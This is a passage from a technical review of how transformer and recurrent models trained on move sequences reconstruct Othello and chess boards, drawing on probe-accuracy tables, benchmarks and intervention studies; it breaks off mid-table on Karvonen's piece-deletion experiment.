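If no move has named q, the square is as it was at the start of the game. Otherwise, let move λ be the last to name q. If move λ started on q, the square is empty. If it ended on q, the piece that moved is still there, and it is White's if λ is odd and Black's if λ is even. For example, after move 8, the last move to name b5 is move 7, which left it, so b5 is empty. The last move to name c6 is move 4, which landed there, so c6 has a black piece.

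The last-change rule from Othello also applies to chess, without the step that made it difficult, because the input names the squares. A first-layer attention head could in principle find the right move. But as in Othello, a head's single set of weights has to serve all 64 squares, so the model would need many specialized heads or a way to make recent moves outweigh older ones.

The lookup doesn't give the kind of piece. To find out what stands on a4 after move 7, a model has to ask what stood on b5 before that move. Move 5 put it there from f1, and no earlier move names f1, so it is the bishop that started there. In symbols,

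piece(q, t) = piece(s, j − 1), where j = λ(q, t) and s is the square that move j started on

The chain has one link for every move the piece has made. If each layer followed one link, a model would need about ten layers to locate a queen that had moved ten times. But the chain involves only one piece, whereas the colour of an Othello disc depends on the colours of its neighbours, which depend on those of their own neighbours. Mozer and colleagues give this kind of independence, which lets a model update the locations of two objects separately, as one reason transformers track states as well as they do.

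A model could also shorten the chain. Only a knight can go from g1 to f3, so that move alone identifies the piece. The move f1b5 is a long diagonal, so the piece must be a bishop or a queen. The move b5a4 goes one square diagonally backwards, which a bishop, a queen or a king could do, so the model needs the chain to tell which it is. It could then merge links in pairs, as in the doubling method for rearrangements, so that eight links take three layers.

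### What each notation leaves out

Piece-letter notation reverses the problem. "Ba4" says outright that a bishop now stands on a4, but not that b5 is empty.

| | b5a4 | Ba4 |
|---|---|---|
| Square filled | named | named |
| Kind of piece | whatever stood on b5 | named |
| Square emptied | named | wherever that bishop stood |

To find the square a bishop left, the model has to find where that bishop last landed. This is easy because each bishop stays on squares of one colour. For knights and rooks, the model has to work out which of the two could have made the move, so it needs the positions of both.

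Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that tracking a chess board in source-target notation is formally hard. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. Black can swap the pieces on a8 and c8 in six moves (a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8, a6a8) while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. A rook or a queen could make any of these six moves, so no move in the notation shows which piece is which. Finding the rook after a long series of swaps requires following it through all of them, which is again the problem of tracking five objects as they are rearranged.

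If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the board through games of every length. The proof concerns games without a length limit and ignores draws by repetition, so it doesn't rule out an 8-layer model that handles ordinary games. Merrill and colleagues add that piece-letter notation may make the task easier. It does in their construction, since the last black move beginning with R gives the rook's square.

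Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, measured how piece letters affect learning. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters on human games in source-target notation, with one token for the starting square and one for the destination. In some versions, they inserted the piece letter before a random 15–25% of the training moves. They tested each model by giving it 51 to 100 moves of a new game and the starting square of the next move, with no letters, and checking whether its top prediction was a legal destination. The table shows two kinds of error in 1,000 test cases.

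| Training games | Letters in training | Move impossible for that kind of piece | Another piece in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | none | 168 | 48 |
| 15,000 | some | 20 | 58 |
| 50,000 | none | 16 | 30 |
| 50,000 | some | 3 | 30 |
| 200,000 | none | 1 | 10 |
| 200,000 | some | 0 | 19 |

The first kind of error is what we would expect from a model that lost track of the chain. Including letters in training nearly eliminated it, even though the test didn't include them. With 200,000 training games, the model learned the chain without the letters. The letters didn't reduce the second kind of error, which makes sense because they add no information about which squares are occupied.

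Blocked paths were the more persistent problem. This is a little surprising, since source-target notation makes occupied squares easy to look up, but a queen crossing the board needs several squares to be empty at once. Toshniwal and colleagues found that illegal moves through blocked paths were longer on average than legal moves.

### Castling, en passant and promotion

Three kinds of move break the simple lookup or the chain:

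| Move | Source-target | Piece-letter | What the simple method gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castling | e1g1 | O-O | the rook, which also moves from h1 to f1 |
| En passant | e5d6 | exd6 | the captured pawn, which stood on d5 |
| Promotion | a7a8q | a8=Q | the kind of piece, if the chain runs past the promotion |

Move 9 in the example is castling, which moves the rook from h1 to f1. The last move to include f1 is move 5, when the bishop left, so the lookup wrongly treats f1 as empty. No move includes h1, so the lookup also wrongly leaves the rook there. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, note that source-target notation marks promotion but not castling, and a rook or a queen can also play e1g1.

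Still, a model can recognize castling without following any chain. A king that has moved can't castle, and nothing can capture a king, so e1g1 is castling exactly when no earlier move has included e1. The model then has to update four squares for that one move.

En passant is harder. When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn beside its new square may capture it on the next move as though it had advanced only one. According to *Chess_db* (2026), which describes software for handling chess games, at most one square is available for en passant at any time, and only just after a two-square advance. Suppose Black has just played d7d5 and White replies e5d6. The pawn on d5 disappears if the white piece is a pawn, but stays if it is a bishop, queen or king. Working out whether d5 is occupied therefore requires following the chain of moves to identify the piece that came from e5.

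Promotion is the easiest of the three, because both notations name the new piece. A chain that reaches a7a8q should stop there and return "queen", because continuing would lead to a pawn's starting square.

### Cutting off the early moves

A model that carried the whole board forward would lose little if it could no longer see old moves. To test how much their transformer relies on old moves, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a version whose attention reached back only 50 tokens, or 25 moves. They also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that have to carry information forward. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model's top prediction was a legal destination.

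| Model | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full history | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Transformer, last 50 tokens | 69.5 | 86.0 | 95.8 |
| LSTM | 60.2 | 73.8 | 93.4 |

The 95.8 figure is doubtful. In the published results for 200,000 games, the 50-token model and an unrelated model called Performer have identical scores on all five measures, so one row is probably a copying error. The results for the two smaller training sets are more reliable.

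The drop of about seven points at 50,000 games suggests that the full model gets part of the board directly from moves more than 25 turns old, which favours rebuilding. But 86% is a high score for a model that can't attend directly to the first half of most of the test games. The limit applies to each layer separately, so one layer can carry information forward 25 moves, and 12 layers can carry it across a whole game. Some of the board must have reached the last column through columns in between, as the colour of an old Othello disc can. Pieces that never moved also need little tracking. The results fit a mixture of both methods better than either one alone.

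The LSTMs scored poorly, so carrying the board state forward isn't necessarily the better method for chess, though they were also smaller, with 24 to 32 million parameters.

### Which earlier moves the heads read

In *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024), Davis and Sukthankar looked at where the attention heads in Toshniwal and colleagues' transformer get their information. They ran the model on the first 10 moves of 1,000 games and averaged each head's attention weights over the games. Of the 144 heads, 37 followed one of four regular patterns, and 32 of those were in the first seven layers.

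Twenty heads, the largest group, attend to the past moves of one player and resemble the mine-heads and yours-heads in Othello-GPT. Another seven attend only to source squares or only to destination squares. Seven more attend to a specific set of squares at one stage of a move and spread their attention evenly at other stages. The last three attend to past sources when predicting a source and to past destinations when predicting a destination. Separating sources from destinations is useful for the lookup because a move empties its source square and fills its destination square.

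A model would need these patterns to gather moves for a lookup, but they don't show that it performs one. A head that searched for the last move to name a particular square would attend to a different place in each game. Averaging over 1,000 games would blur its attention into an even spread, so the method tends to miss the most interesting heads. Ten moves are also too few for long chains. Davis and Sukthankar say they set aside the question of how the model represents the board.

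Nobody appears to have published a chess counterpart of the played and flipped circuits. The literature review in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions several studies of attention heads in chess models, but those models receive the board as input, so they don't have to rebuild it. The same is true of the models in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which traces features through the program Leela Chess Zero, and in *Chessformer* (2026). Karvonen's is the only work in that review on a model trained on move lists, and it tests what the model represents without tracing how the representation arises.

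A chess model might have two features per square, "landed on" and "left", in place of the Othello model's "played" and "flipped". Nanda and colleagues compared the Othello model's weights with probe directions. The same method would apply directly to Toshniwal and colleagues' chess model, where every square is a token, but it would be harder to use on Karvonen's models because they split a square's name into two characters.

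### Where the board appears in Karvonen's models

Karvonen trained separate linear probes on every layer of his two models. In the 8-layer model, the probes predicted the board most accurately at layer 6. In the 16-layer model, they didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12.

Both models therefore finish the board about three quarters of the way through their layers. The shallower model finished by layer 6, and the deeper model took twice as many layers. So either working out a chess board doesn't take a fixed number of steps, or training doesn't always lead a model to finish as early as it can. The extra layers were useful, because the deeper model's best probe got 0.4% of squares wrong, compared with 0.9% for the shallower model's. Those layers may have followed longer chains or corrected rough guesses, but the probe results can't show which.

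The layer where a probe's accuracy peaks is an upper limit on how many layers the computation needs. Six layers are enough to get nearly every square right in human games, and the models' input limit allows games of about 184 moves, so the models cannot be working out the board by applying one move per layer.

The early layers also seem to do a different job in chess. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe already classifies about 91% of squares correctly after the first layer. The chess model's first layer contains very little information about the board, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). Features learned from that layer's activations scored an F1 of only 0.01 at reconstructing the board, excluding pieces still on their starting squares. This is probably because the model reads the game one character at a time and first has to combine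 "N", "f" and "3" into a move. The correct board is unclear halfway through a move, so the researchers measured it only at the full stops in the game text.

The F1 scores for individual pieces don't show whether the awkward moves cause errors. In the 8-layer model, the opponent's rooks had the lowest score, 0.973, which could reflect castling. In the 16-layer model, the opponent's king had the lowest, 0.983.

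### Transformers against recurrent networks

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, compared architectures on the task of working out the board. Their models receive a game in source-target notation, one token per move, and after each move must output the complete state of the game rather than predict the next move. The state has 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. A board counts as correct only if all 75 are right.

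A transformer and three recent recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet) were trained on 10 million human games from Lichess, then tested on new human games and on games of random legal moves. Random games are much longer, averaging about 328 moves against 69 for human games, so one test cut them to the lengths of the human games. The table gives the percentage of boards that were entirely correct, first for the transformer and then as a range across the three recurrent networks.

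| Layers | Transformer's parameters | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 million | 26.7 / 41.2–52.0 | 12.4 / 19.4–26.5 | 2.6 / 4.1–5.7 |
| 2 | 7.8 million | 74.4 / 96.6–99.1 | 39.1 / 74.7–88.4 | 8.6 / 33.2–36.2 |
| 4 | 18.1 million | 99.86 / 99.85–99.94 | 92.5 / 94.4–98.1 | 59.5 / 56.9–70.9 |
| 6 | 36.7 million | 99.96 / 99.95–99.99 | 97.4 / 96.6–99.0 | 72.9 / 61.2–81.1 |

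The transformer is far behind at the two smaller sizes. On human games the gap disappears at four layers, and the largest models of all four types are nearly perfect. To check that this wasn't simple memorization, Walker and Lyons tested the largest transformer on boards that never occurred in the training games, and it still scored 99.95%.

The gaps between the models persist longer on random games, but the transformer doesn't always come last. With six layers, it beat SLiCE on the shortened random games and Gated DeltaNet on the full-length ones. Random games have less familiar boards than human games and also run longer, and the shortened games separate these two effects. The largest transformer lost less than three points on unfamiliar boards at ordinary lengths, and another 24 with the extra length.

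Chains are longer in longer games. Each of the 32 pieces moves about twice on average in a human game of 69 moves, and more than ten times in a random game of 328 moves. Some of the lost accuracy also comes from the move counters. On the full-length random games, the largest transformer got all 64 squares right on 81.3% of boards and both counters right on 84.9%. It got almost no boards fully correct after 400 moves. Few human games last that long, so the training data contained hardly any counter values that high.

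Balogh and Jelasity saw a similar collapse in many of their 12-layer models, which they had trained on games of at most 150 moves. They took it as a sign that the models have no representation of the board that works independently of length. A rule for updating the board by one move should work as well at move 151 as at move 150. But either method of producing the board would work less well past the training limit, because the models use a learned vector for each place in the sequence and training never adjusted the vectors beyond that limit.

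Walker and Lyons suggest that networks with explicit recurrent updates are better suited to tracking a changing state. That is a natural reading of the first two rows, and theory supports it, since a recurrent network doesn't need more layers to handle more moves. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues on a version of the five-object problem, one-layer recurrent networks handled sequences of any length, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew.

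The smallest transformers are extremely shallow. With one layer, no column can use what another has computed about a piece, and two layers allow only one such step. The poor scores may therefore show only that a transformer needs a few layers for chess, and Toshniwal and colleagues' model has 12.

Matching the models by number of parameters doesn't remove this problem, because most of the parameters in the small models are outside the layers. The vocabulary has 20,482 move tokens, fewer than a tenth of which ever occur in a game, and each has its own starting vector. At a width of 128, these vectors take up about 2.6 million of the smallest transformer's 3.1 million parameters, while another layer would add only about 0.26 million. The comparison at "3 million parameters" is therefore between single layers.

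Results for weaker recurrent networks also complicate the theoretical explanation. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba, an earlier relative of Mamba-3, shares the formal limits of transformers. Walker and Lyons group its successor, Mamba-2, with the architectures that struggle to track states. Yet with two layers, Mamba-2 got 68.4% of boards right on the shortened random games, compared with 39.1% for the transformer, so formal limits can't fully explain the gap at that size. A simplified SLiCE did worse than the transformer with one layer (9.8% against 12.4%) but better with two.

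The benchmark is therefore good evidence that recurrent networks need fewer layers than transformers to track a chess board, but little evidence that they track it better than a transformer with enough layers. A clearer test would keep the transformer's width at 128 or 256 and vary only the number of layers, from one to about eight. If its scores on random games matched those of the recurrent networks after three or four layers, depth would explain the gap. The test should also score castling, en passant and promotion separately, which Walker and Lyons leave for later work.

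## What probe accuracy shows about updating

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations after any move and get about 99% of the squares right. This accuracy does not establish that the model keeps a board and updates it, even though each reading differs from the one before by little more than the disc that the latest move placed and the discs that it flipped.

The probe reads the boards after moves 19 and 20 from two different vectors, in two different columns. The model needs the board at every position to predict legal moves, so every column should contain a readable board whether the model updates the previous board or recomputes it from all the moves so far. Accurate readings in both columns therefore don't show which of the two it does.

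In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a model on a version of Othello that keeps the usual rule about where discs may go but has no flipping. Every game then fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. Linear probes read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network with random weights, which can't have been updating a board.

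The evidence from standard Othello also supports less than has been concluded from it. Cao and colleagues picked 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, and for each found another legal move from the same board that did not flip that disc. The probe's score for the disc's owner differed by about 14 logits between the two moves, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one. They interpret this as the model updating its board according to the rules. The result shows that the board in a move's column depends correctly on that move, but not where the column got its information about the other discs.

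### How accurate the probes are

The table gives the percentage of squares that probes classified correctly, with layers counted from 1.

| Model and probe | Source | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained network, nonlinear, black/white | Li and colleagues | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Othello, nonlinear, black/white | Li and colleagues | 88.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
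| Othello, untrained network, linear | Nanda and colleagues | – | – | 37.0 |
| Othello, linear, black/white | Nanda and colleagues | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Othello, linear, mine/yours | Nanda and colleagues | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Othello, linear, mine/yours | Garg | – | – | 98.6 |
| Othello, linear, mine/yours | Lee and colleagues | – | – | 99 |
| Othello, linear, mine/yours | Cao and colleagues | – | – | 99.5 |
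| Chess, 8 layers, linear | Karvonen | – | – | 99.1 |
| Chess, 16 layers, linear | Karvonen | – | – | 99.6 |

Nanda and colleagues print their Othello figures under one set of layer headings, but the black/white row seems to start one step earlier, with the vector that enters the first layer. Its first figure is 62.2%, barely above the 61.8% they got by guessing each square's most likely colour at each move. The table here aligns the rows on the assumption that the black/white row does start earlier.

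The untrained networks give very different baselines, 37% and 74%. The 37% is lower than the roughly 47% a probe would score by always answering "empty", so it probably reflects how the probe was trained more than what the network contains. The 74% is more informative, since even random weights preserve some of the list of moves. Garg's record of placements is a stricter baseline. In the mine/yours coding, the linear probe on the model's activations closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. In the black/white coding, even a nonlinear probe closed only 45%.

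In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, and reported up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". That figure doesn't belong in the table because it isn't the accuracy of a probe trained on labelled boards. The result still suggests that more than one kind of network learns the board.

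### Squares and whole boards

A board has 64 squares, so small errors per square add up. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of getting the whole board right would be the accuracy per square raised to the 64th power. An accuracy of 99% per square would give about 53%, and 99.6% would give about 77%. The table applies the same formula to the linear mine/yours probes of Nanda and colleagues.

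| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares right (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Wrong squares per board | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole boards right, if errors were independent (%) | 0.2 | 3 | 16 | 33 | 53 | 68 | 77 | 73 |

Errors almost certainly aren't independent, because a model that misjudges one end of a line can get several discs wrong at once, and some boards are harder than others. Clustered errors leave more boards with no errors, so the real share of perfect boards is probably higher than the figure in the last row. The average number of wrong squares doesn't depend on whether errors are independent, and it sets a lower limit on that share. At least 36% of boards must be perfect if the average is 0.64 wrong squares per board, and at least 74% if it is 0.256.

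The percentages also include the empty squares, which the model gets right easily. Over a game, the board has on average about 34 discs and 30 empty squares. If all the mistakes are on discs, a 1% error rate over all squares means an error rate of nearly 2% on discs.

If a model worked out each board only from the previous one, its errors could grow, because applying the rules of Othello to a board with one wrong disc can produce a board with several. At these accuracies, such a model would have to handle a wrong disc on as many as a quarter of its boards, even at its best layer.

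### Do errors last?

Checking whether a disc the probe gets wrong is still wrong after the next move would be more informative than average accuracy. If the model strictly carried the board forward from column to column, the mistake should reappear in every later column until a move flips the disc or the error happens to cancel. If the model instead worked out the board in each column from the moves alone, the mistake would reappear only when the same difficulty came up again.

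The usual accuracy figures don't show whether a probe makes many brief errors or a few lasting ones. Brodjian and colleagues count an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move in standard Othello. With about 33 discs on the board before a move, each disc has roughly a 7% chance of flipping, so an error that lasted until the disc next flipped would last about 15 moves on average. At 99.5% accuracy, a probe that reads all 64 squares after each move of a 59-move game gets about 19 readings wrong. Those could be 19 mistakes that each last one move, or one or two that each last about 15.

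Nobody seems to have published this count, though the existing probes would be enough to do it. But rebuilding from records could also produce lasting errors. If a flip were missing from column 12's record, every later column that read from column 12 would have the same error. Errors that disappear without a flip would therefore be stronger evidence against strict carrying, which can't remove them. The correction of D3 in the bachelor's thesis is one example, but only in the provisional board.

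The comparison would also have to be layer by layer, because column 19 can use only the lower layers of column 18. A mistake that first appears at the top of column 18 can't spread to column 19, but one corrected in column 18's last layers may already have spread.

### Accuracy along a game

Suppose the model worked out each board only from the previous one and completed one more board with each layer. If the remaining boards were about 81% accurate, the most that Garg's record of placements allows, the average accuracy over a game would be about 82% after four layers and 84% after all eight. The probes of Nanda and colleagues reached 98.3% and 99.5% at the same depths.

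The bachelor's thesis measured a linear probe's accuracy at each layer and position, excluding empty squares. In each layer, the probe was very accurate up to some position and then got worse. Strict carrying predicts the same general pattern, but with a much earlier drop. Rebuilding also predicts a drop, because later moves have longer runs of discs around them, more possible sets of flips and a longer history to combine.

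The accounts differ more in how the start of the drop should move from layer to layer:

| How the model gets the board | Where accuracy should start to fall |
|---|---|
| Strict carrying, one move per layer | one move later with each layer |
| Merging moves into pairs, fours and eights | twice as late with each layer |
| Improving rough boards over several rounds | later with each layer, at no fixed rate |
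| Looking up finished records in one step | at about the same move in every layer after the lookup |

The thesis describes the drop but doesn't measure how it moves. That would be easy to test, and the average accuracies already make the first row very unlikely.

Accuracy also falls late in the game, even at the layers where the average is highest. Nanda and colleagues found that a growing share of boards were not completely right at any layer towards the end. They weren't sure whether the model doesn't need a perfect board by then because simpler features suffice, or uses simpler features because it can't compute the board.

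Labelling could explain some of the drop, because the odd/even labels that Nanda and colleagues used are wrong after a forfeited turn. Cao and colleagues note that the vocabulary has a token for a pass, but the games in their corpus never contain it, so a forfeit appears only as one player moving twice in a row. When they replayed each game to determine whose turn it was, average accuracy was almost the same, at 99.4–99.5% over the last three layers. Forfeits therefore can't affect average accuracy much, though they could still affect accuracy at the last few moves.

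Cao and colleagues report that the model puts 7.1% of its probability on illegal moves at move 58, but this is weaker evidence of a late decline than it looks. The figure accumulates risk over the game so far, so it would tend to rise even if every move were equally risky. Of the 1,000 games that the model generated by sampling from its own predictions, 885 were legal throughout, which implies an average risk of an illegal move of about 0.2% per move.

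### Probes for the previous board

If the model carried the board forward, the previous board would have to be somewhere in the current column, and the linear probes in the study of the 6-by-6 model did read it there. (In that model, a probe for disc ownership got 99.1% of the occupied squares right halfway through the sixth layer.)

This would be good evidence for carrying if there were no other way for the previous board to be readable, but there is. Write b(t) for the state of a square after move t, with +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty, always from the point of view of the player about to move. Let c(t) be 1 if move t flipped the disc there, and p(t) be 1 if move t filled the square. Both are otherwise 0. Then

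b(t−1) = −b(t) − 2c(t) − p(t)

The four-move example game shows how this works at move 4:

| Square | What move 4 did | b(4) | c(4) | p(4) | b(3) from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | nothing | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1, "yours" |
| D4 | flipped the disc | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1, "yours" |
| C4 | placed the disc | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0, empty |

The formula is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can recover the previous board from any column that linearly represents the current board, the flipped discs and the latest move, even if that column never received the previous board. Othello-GPT represents all three. The formula can also be rearranged to give the current board from the previous one, so the probes can't show which board the model computed first.

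The order of events within a column might show whether the model updates an earlier board. If attention brings in the previous board and the MLP then applies the move, a probe for the previous board should be more accurate than a probe for the current one between those two steps, and less accurate after the MLP. The 6-by-6 study trained probes between attention and the MLP, so the comparison needs no new method. D3 followed this order in the one case that the thesis traced. Even a clear result would not show whether attention had copied one previous board or combined several.

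*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives evidence against a separate stored copy of the previous board. The researchers trained a probe for each square at the end of the sixth layer, using 50,000 games, and the probes got 99.4% of squares right. After the researchers removed the probes' directions from the activations, newly trained probes got only 33%. If the previous board and the flips had been stored in other directions, the new probes could have combined them to recover the current board.

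I would not rely on this too heavily, because 33% is again below the score for always answering "empty".

Either the figure gives the three answers equal weight, or the second probe trained badly. Removing the "yours" direction may also have damaged the flipped feature, which overlaps with that direction.

### Legal moves before the board

If the model always worked out the board before the legal moves, the finished board should appear at an earlier layer than the legal moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the model's final step to each layer's output and found the earliest layer at which its top N predictions were all legal, where N is the number of legal moves.

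From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came before the finished board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Requiring every square to be right is strict, but the legal moves still often came first when a board counted as finished with 90% of its squares right, or with just the squares that make each legal move possible right.

The test for legal moves is also easier late in the game. With 30 empty squares and 10 legal moves, there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 squares, and knowing only which squares are empty is almost no help. With six empty squares and five legal moves, there are six ways, or only one if every empty square is legal. At that stage, the model can do well with the occupied squares, which it has after one round of attention, and a little information about the edges and neighbours of each empty square.

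Correct predictions late in a game don't show that the model has a correct board, and an incorrect board may not hurt those predictions much. This is a slight reason to doubt strict carrying, under which a mistake at move 35 would harm every later prediction and training would strongly discourage such mistakes. The reason is only slight because editing the model's board still changes its late predictions, so the model still uses the board.

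### The distance between neighbouring columns

Cao and colleagues looked for signs of the rules in how far the activations move from one column to the next. They took the residual stream z(t) after the sixth layer and measured the step

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

which is the ordinary distance between the two vectors. They compared each step with the usual step at the same point in legal games. To score a move, they compared the four steps starting at that move with the four before it. Steps around illegal moves tended to be shorter.

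The score identifies illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68. A random illegal move therefore scores higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUROC is highest for moves to an empty square that outflank nothing (0.76) and lowest for moves to an occupied square (0.60). At the best cut-off, the score misses about a third of illegal moves and wrongly flags about a third of legal ones.

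In the mine/yours coding, an illegal move that puts a disc on an empty square and flips nothing changes more labels than a legal move does. Suppose there are n discs on the board and a legal move flips f of them. The n − f unflipped discs change labels and one empty square becomes "yours", so n − f + 1 squares change, which is at most n because f is at least 1. The illegal move changes n + 1 squares. If step length measured how much of the board had changed, illegal moves would have longer steps. Their steps are shorter, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps a missing flipped feature, a more weakly encoded board, or the three later moves that the score includes.

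The step is the difference between the final vectors of columns 19 and 20, which exists however the model computed them. The model doesn't perform the step as an operation, because column 20 starts from the vector for its own move rather than from column 19's final vector. The finding may help spot illegal moves, but it fits both accounts.

### Two move orders, one board

Different games can reach the same board. In the example game, Black plays C5, White plays C6 and Black plays D6. If Black instead plays D6 first and C5 third, the board after three moves is the same. In both cases, D5 has flipped three times and White moves next.

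*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model treats two sequences that lead to the same state alike. The test looks for continuations that the model accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other, where accepting a continuation means giving every move in it more than a set probability, such as 1%. A model that had the rules right would have no such continuations. A companion test checks whether the model accepts different continuations after sequences that lead to different states.

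A model's activations can encode the right state while its predictions still depend on how it got there. For example, a transformer trained on taxi routes generated as random walks through Manhattan almost always predicted a possible next turn, and a linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection 99% of the time. But the model scored only 0.50 out of 1 on a test of whether its predictions agree after different sequences that reach the same state.

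Vafa and colleagues tested both of the Othello models that Li and colleagues trained. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on tournament games treated the two openings differently in most pairs that reach the same board. When the researchers replaced some of the models' moves with other legal moves, the tournament model soon produced illegal games, while the random-game model was nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests made the two models look similar, but Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had already separated them to some extent. At the best layer, the probes got 9.4% of squares wrong for the tournament model and 1.7% for the random-game model.

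High probe accuracy does not by itself show that a model stores a single board and updates it, because a model that rebuilt the board accurately from the moves would score well too. Brodjian and colleagues describe a relevant idea from computational mechanics, the causal state, which is the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. Two histories share a causal state if they lead to the same predictions. In Othello, the board and the player to move determine every possible continuation. Any model that predicts perfectly must therefore make the same predictions after two move orders that lead to the same board and player to move, however its layers compute them.

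For a stronger test, researchers could play the same further moves after both orders and compare the activations in the later columns at each layer. If the model strictly carries the board forward, columns after the two games reach the same position would receive the same board and have no other source for it, so their middle layers should match closely. If the model rebuilds the board, every later column would still read a different history in each game, because C5 was played at move 1 in one and move 3 in the other.

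### One list of moves, two boards

Chawla and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which one list of moves leads to different boards under different rules. Some of their models learned both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a run. Many lists of moves are legal in both games, so the model has to allow for either board until a move reveals which game is being played.

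Probes could read both boards from the same column. On squares where the two games disagree, the probe for the variant became less accurate as the game went on. The model seems to store one shared board with corrections. The fourth-layer MLP writes a strong signal about squares where the games differ and almost nothing about the rest, and the size of the signal tracks how often the games disagree on that square (a correlation of 0.975). In the first four layers, a probe for which game is being played does no better than one given only the moves and their numbers, but from the fifth layer on it is about 90% accurate.

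A model that strictly carried a board would have to choose a rule at every move or carry two boards from the start. The late signal is easier to explain if each column first gets a rough board that suits both games and then adjusts it, though the adjustments could come from earlier columns.

The other mixture paired ordinary Othello with the variant that removes outflanked discs. The two games diverge so fast that, of 20 million random games of the variant, only about 19 would still be legal in both after ten moves. A move list longer than ten moves that is legal in both therefore almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such lists, probes at layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%, though the same moves determine both boards.

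This contrast is the best evidence that an accurate probe reflects work done by the model. The list of moves contains enough information for either board, but the probes recover only the one the model uses. The contrast also shows that the choice between boards happens early. When Chawla and colleagues added a direction for "this is the variant" at layer 2, accuracy on the variant's board at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. The model could still produce part of a board it had not been using, which suggests that it works the board out afresh from the moves. This evidence would be stronger if the added direction had affected only the latest column, because a change to every column could also have altered a board passed from one column to the next.

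## What interventions show about updating

Interventions test whether a model uses the board that probes find in its activations. In both Othello and chess, changing that board mostly changes the predicted moves to match, so these models use it to predict moves. The published experiments are less informative about where the board came from, because they change the activations at one position in the move sequence and then read the result from that same position.

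### Editing the current board

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind, with their nonlinear probes. They chose a square and a new state for it, then moved the activation vector in small steps towards a point where the probe would report the new state:

x' = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board, and α sets the step size. The edit changed only the activations at the latest move, starting at a chosen layer and repeating after every layer above it. Starting at layer 4 worked best. Earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and edits that start in the last few layers leave the model too little computation to work out the new legal moves.

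Nanda and colleagues replaced the steps by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction once at each layer. To score the model, both groups took its N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

| Edit | Source | Errors per board, no edit | Errors per board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, board reachable in play | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
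| Change a disc's colour, board unreachable in play | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, single direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, single direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors per board therefore means that the edited model made a mistake on at most 5% of the boards. The unreachable boards are the harder test, because the model can't have learned what to predict for them from its training games.

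The edits also work late in the game, when the model sometimes predicts the legal moves before its representation of the board is fully accurate. On 1,000 boards from after move 30, Nanda and colleagues reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once by adding up the vectors for the separate edits and applying the sum at every layer of the latest position. The errors stayed close to zero, but the researchers tried every combination of ten strengths per edit, separately for each test board. Combined edits can therefore produce the right moves, but they might do worse with a fixed strength.

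Chawla and colleagues trained models on two games and found that they could edit a model's representation of one game's board almost as well with the other game's probe as with that game's own. This held even for ordinary Othello and the variant that removes outflanked discs, where the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67.

### Deleting chess pieces

Karvonen deleted a piece from the chess models' internal board. He found a piece that the model was about to move, then subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. The model then chose a move with the piece missing from its internal board, although the game text still implied that it was there. He sampled five moves on each of 5,000 boards.

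| Model | Edit | Legal on the original board (%) | Legal on the altered board (%) |
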